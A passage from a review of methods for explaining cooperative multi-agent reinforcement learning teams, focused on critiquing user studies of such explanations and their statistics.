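| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires agents to reason about hidden information and coordinate on it. Only the particle worlds had all four properties in every scenario. In most of the others, agents that react only to the current observation do as well as agents with memory.

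The figures for coordination look better, but the criterion was weak, since a scenario counted if any agent under any training method scored above the average for randomly shuffled actions. The scores for synchronous coupling are especially doubtful. Agents without memory choose independently once their current observations are fixed, as the product formula for joint policies shows, so their true synchronous coupling is zero. A positive score has to come from what agents remember or from errors in the estimate.

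The measures can also miss real dependence. If a cook sees its partner and always steps out of the way, it is reacting to the partner, but private information flow is zero because the partner's position is already part of the cook's own observations. The original Overcooked kitchens are fully observable, which may explain their low counts. Tessera and colleagues caution that their measures capture statistical dependence and can't establish causes. They also caution that the measures describe only the trained teams they examined, and other teams that could solve the task may differ.

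Direct counts of cooperation in Overcooked support their conclusion. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) count an instance of cooperation when one player's action creates a condition that the other's later action needs, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The onion has to end up in a served soup, and passing it back and forth doesn't count. In a kitchen where each cook can manage alone, teams from two training methods both earned a reward of 120, but one averaged 10.2 instances of cooperation and the other 1.8. When 36 people played with trained agents, reward and cooperation had a correlation of 0.81 in a kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in one that didn't.

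Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that left onions on the counter for them. The agents ignored 76% to 100% of these offers, depending on the training method. An interpreter that explained such an agent's work as a response to its partner would usually be wrong, and the team's reward wouldn't reveal the error.

When agents barely depend on each other, explaining their actions as teamwork adds little to prediction, so high fidelity is not evidence of teamwork. A simple control is to fit the interpreter again without predicates about teammates. If it predicts the agents equally well, the log doesn't support the explanation's claims about teamwork. The researcher can then move the teammate in the simulator and see whether the agent's action changes.

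If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the agent isn't responding to the teammate now, though the teammate may still have shaped its policy during training. This difference matters to anyone planning to pair the engineer with a new medic.

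## Testing explanations on people

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader. Studies with people have measured whether readers like an explanation, whether it helps them answer questions about the team, and whether it helps them predict an agent's next action. An explanation that succeeds on one of these measures may fail on another. Someone who reads that the engineer explores every room before clearing any rubble may find the sentence clear and satisfying, yet still expect the engineer to stop to clear the next pile.

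### Liking an explanation

Wang and colleagues recruited participants for their Ms. Pacman study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In one task, people saw ten scenes, each with a saliency map. In the other, they saw scenes with a saliency map and a sentence. They rated how appropriately the map or the sentence explained Ms. Pacman's current move, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group of 75 read sentences from the hand-written rules, and another group of 75 read sentences from the trained network:

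| Source of the sentences | Rating of the sentence | Rating of the map alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5.11 | 4.89 |
| Trained network | 5.08 | 4.93 |

Both differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but neither exceeds a quarter of a point. The sentences were also shown in addition to the map, so they had the advantage of extra information. Participants could not check whether a ghost named in a sentence had influenced the network.

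In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, people who used saliency maps to predict Ms. Pacman's next move were right about 60% of the time, no better than people who saw sequences of screenshots. Wang and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted too many objects at once, and developed the sentences partly for this reason. But they did not repeat this harder prediction test with the sentences.

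Wai and colleagues had 31 people, some familiar with strategy games and some not, watch ten StarCraft episodes. Participants saw each episode first without an explanation and then with the timetable from MEASE. They rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the short battle, the median scores were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for both usefulness and satisfaction. For the mission with eight strategic points, they were 4.0 for clarity, 3.9 for usefulness and 3.8 for satisfaction.

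These ratings are hard to interpret because no participant saw a rival explanation. One of the six statements was that the explanation "contains accurate information", but viewers could check this only against the video, not against the networks. Participants also did not have to show that they understood the timetable. For much of the long mission, it lists "no operation" beside a direction of movement. In the original StarCraft benchmark, only destroyed units take this action, so the entry probably means that two of the four tanks were already lost. A question about the entry would have shown whether viewers noticed this.

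### Answering questions about the team

Boggess, Kraus and Feng tested comprehension directly in three papers. They recruited 245 people in total through university mailing lists and paid bonuses for correct answers. Each participant used both the new explanations and a comparison method, answering different questions with each. They then rated both on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability (whether the explanation helped them answer), and what they learned from it about the robots' reliability and trustworthiness.

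| Explanation tested | People | Compared with | Correct answers | Ratings significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the most probable mission (2022) | 116 | animation of the same mission | 1.8 against 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers with the relevance filter (2022) | the same 116 | answers without the filter | 5.2 against 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Reasons why a proposed order fails (2023) | 88 | an adapted single-agent method | 3.1 against 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
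| Summaries for agents without a common clock (2025) | 20 | one policy graph per agent | 4.25 against 3.1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Answers for agents without a common clock (2025) | 21 | merged answers from single-agent graphs | higher for "when", "why not" and "what" | 7 of 7 |

The first row shows that people's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well they understand it. People answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart as with the animation, but on average they did not rate the chart higher for understanding, reliability or trust. The researchers suspect that people like animation even though a chart is quicker to read.

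The significance tests in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* appear to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave several. This makes the results look more precise than they are. But with 116 people and differences this large, a correct analysis would almost certainly reach the same conclusion.

The 2025 summaries had a similar result. Participants saw a table of which robot does which task, a list of ordering rules, and the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, instead of the Hasse diagrams themselves. The questions asked who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. Boggess and colleagues told participants how accurately they had answered before asking for ratings, but participants still rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. The researchers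 suggest that people were more used to the flowchart style of the policy graphs.

The 2023 study also illustrates how an incomplete explanation can mislead people. Participants saw a plan the robots could carry out, one they could not, and an explanation of why the second plan failed. They then judged a third plan by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". In the published example, the second plan had two faults: it put the obstacle before the fire, and robot I tried to rescue the victim without robot III. The third plan corrected only the order. The comparison method reported only the first fault, so the third plan would look feasible to anyone who relied on that explanation.

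With that method, people averaged 0.6 correct answers out of 4, or 15%, compared with about 33% for picking one of the three options at random. They may have trusted the incomplete explanation and answered "yes", or sensibly answered "not sure", which would also have counted as wrong. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* does not report which. But participants did not rate the incomplete explanations significantly lower for completeness. The researchers point out that people didn't know how many faults a plan had, so they could not tell that one was missing.

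These studies are good evidence that people can use information about cooperation when an explanation contains it, but weaker evidence that the new methods beat strong alternatives. This is because most of the comparison methods were designed for single agents and left out facts needed to answer the questions. The comparison between the chart and the animation is the fairest, since both present the same mission.

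Correct answers don't prove that an explanation is true. Participants in the 2023 study answered questions about what followed from the explanation they were given. If the program had wrongly reported that the team must fight the fire first, a participant who believed it would have reached the "correct" conclusion about the third plan while being wrong about the team.

### Predicting the next action

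Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people, mostly university students, an animation of the medic and the engineer without telling them which strategy the agents followed. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, and then predicted again. The explanation was one of four kinds: a language model's account based on the decision path, a language model's account based on raw samples of behaviour, the bare list of conditions on the path, or a human expert's account.

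The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If people predict correctly half the time without an explanation, their odds of being right are 1. An explanation with an odds ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4, so people are right 80% of the time, which is 1.6 times as often rather than four times.

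According to the main text of the paper, the odds of a correct prediction with the decision-path explanation were 4.0 times the odds with no explanation, 14.2 times those with the raw-sample explanation and 18.1 times those with the list of conditions. The paper's appendix assigns the same three numbers to different comparisons: 14.2 for no explanation, 18.1 for raw samples and 4.0 for the list. If people were right half the time without help, and if the ratios can be combined, the two versions would imply these success rates:

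| Explanation | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Based on the decision path | 80% | 93% |
| Based on raw samples | 22% | 44% |
| List of conditions | 18% | 78% |

The main text and the appendix both support the main finding that the decision-path explanation helped people predict. They differ on the list of conditions. It would mislead people badly according to the main text, but help them almost as much as the full explanation according to the appendix. The difference matters to a builder choosing between templates, which Terra and colleagues recommend, and a language model.

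The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 11 for the ratio of 4.0, and about 6 to 33 for the ratio of 14.2. Participants always predicted without an explanation first, so some of the improvement with one may come from having a second try. The comparisons between kinds of explanation don't have this problem.

### As good as an expert?

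Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the decision-path explanations and the expert's, and concluded that the two are on a par. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs of predictions in which one explanation led to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. There were 16 such pairs, and the test gave p = 0.455, which corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. They do not state which explanation did better.

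With so few pairs, only a split of at least 13 to 3 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the expert's explanations were much better and won three quarters of such pairs in the long run, a test with 16 pairs would miss the difference about 60% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with equally good explanations or with a large advantage for either side. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

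### Preferring an explanation that doesn't help

In a separate task, the same participants saw two explanations side by side and rated which was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. The animation in this task also showed what the agent did afterwards, so participants could check each explanation against it.

Participants clearly preferred the decision-path explanations to the lists of conditions. They showed no significant preference for the decision-path explanations over the raw-sample ones, and the measured difference was close to zero, even though the raw-sample explanations had done much worse in the prediction test. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the decision-path ones, although the prediction test had found no significant difference between the two.

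The interviews suggest that some participants rated explanations by their plausibility. They recognised that a raw-sample explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. A builder who chose an interpreter by asking which explanations people preferred would therefore have little reason to choose the decision path over raw samples, and could end up with explanations that make the agents harder to predict.

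Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations. The statements participants marked showed no significant relation to the actual hallucinations, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. They recommend preventing them instead of relying on users to notice them.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence has the same weakness as the comparison with the expert. The odds of marking an explanation as false were 1.6 times higher when it contained a hallucination, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been guessing or may have been fairly good at detecting hallucinations. Real hallucinations in a decision-path explanation also made people less likely to prefer it to the list of conditions, which contained none. This suggests that they noticed something, but it was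 one of many tests and only just significant. The study failed to show that people can detect hallucinations, which is enough reason not to depend on them to do so.

Real hallucinations also had no significant effect on how well people predicted an agent's next move. A reader who learns that the engineer is exploring can predict what it will do next even if the explanation gives the wrong room for a victim, but the same error could send a rescuer to the wrong place.

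### Mathematics questions instead of StarCraft

Yang and colleagues recruited 45 people with backgrounds such as engineering, chemistry and economics. Each read explanations for three randomly chosen samples and tried to infer the right decision. The published comparison covers only mathematics questions:

| How the explanation model was trained | Correct inferences | Rated most logical | Rated least demanding |
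|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rewards | 89% | 60% | 60% |
| ReFT | 64% | 23% | 22% |
| DPO | 59% | 17% | 18% |

The lead in accuracy is large, and participants also preferred the explanations that helped them most. But these questions have no agent to explain, so a good explanation is just a good solution. In StarCraft, the reader has to infer what a unit did, even when that was a mistake. The results therefore don't show that people understand the StarCraft team any better. They also include no score for people who saw the questions without an explanation, and some participants could probably have solved them unaided.

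In a smaller check, 12 people rated samples of the training data from every benchmark on a scale from 1 to 4, based on how easily they could infer the decision. Explanations written for the true decision averaged 3.53, compared with 2.26 for those written for a randomly chosen wrong decision. Because o1-mini wrote both kinds, this check did not test the trained explanation model.

### Experts, long use and faulty teams

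Boggess and colleagues describe their intended user as an operator in the field who has to set priorities during a rescue. The people who tested their explanations had an average age of 22 to 24 and answered an online survey. Experienced operators might gain less from an explanation, because they already know that a rescue takes two robots. They might also be better at spotting a false explanation.

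*CausalXRL* (2026) includes what it calls a human expert study, on a strategy game in which an agent builds workers, barracks and fighting units. The questions cover more than the agent's next move. In one, participants see that the enemy is building heavy units and choose the agent's plan from eight options. One group received causal models of the agent's decisions, while the control group could look back at earlier states of the game. The first group could not look back, so the study compares two sources of information and cannot show how much the causal models add to an ordinary recording. A test on a team of agents could use similar questions, such as which robot will give up its own task to help another.

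All the studies of team explanations were also short. The MEASE study took about half an hour per person, and most of the others had 4 to 21 questions. An operator who works with the same robots for months will learn many of their habits by watching, so the benefit of explanations may shrink. Operators may also stop reading explanations that have been right for weeks, and then miss one that shows the team's behavior has changed after retraining.

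Average scores can hide overreliance on wrong explanations. Suppose people predict 60% of the engineer's moves correctly without help, and an explanation points to the right move 85% of the time. People who always follow it will be right 85% of the time, which looks like a success. But they will be wrong in the other 15% of cases, even where they would have predicted correctly on their own. To measure overreliance, a researcher could give some participants an explanation that names the wrong strategy and compare their predictions with those of people who received no explanation. None of the studies did this. The 2023 study comes closest, because its comparison method left out faults, but its scores don't separate misplaced trust from uncertainty.

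None of them asked people to catch a faulty team either, although developers and safety inspectors need explanations for this purpose. A researcher could train one sound team and one with a planted fault, such as an engineer that never clears rubble in corner rooms. Some participants would receive explanations and others only recordings, and all would decide whether the team was ready for use. The study would have to count false alarms as well as detections. If 80% of those who read explanations reject the faulty team but 75% also reject the sound one, the explanations have made them suspicious without helping them tell the teams apart.

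Reassuring explanations could even make faults harder to find. A developer who sees the engineer pass a blocked corner room might suspect a fault, then read an explanation that the engineer is saving the rubble for later and approve the team.
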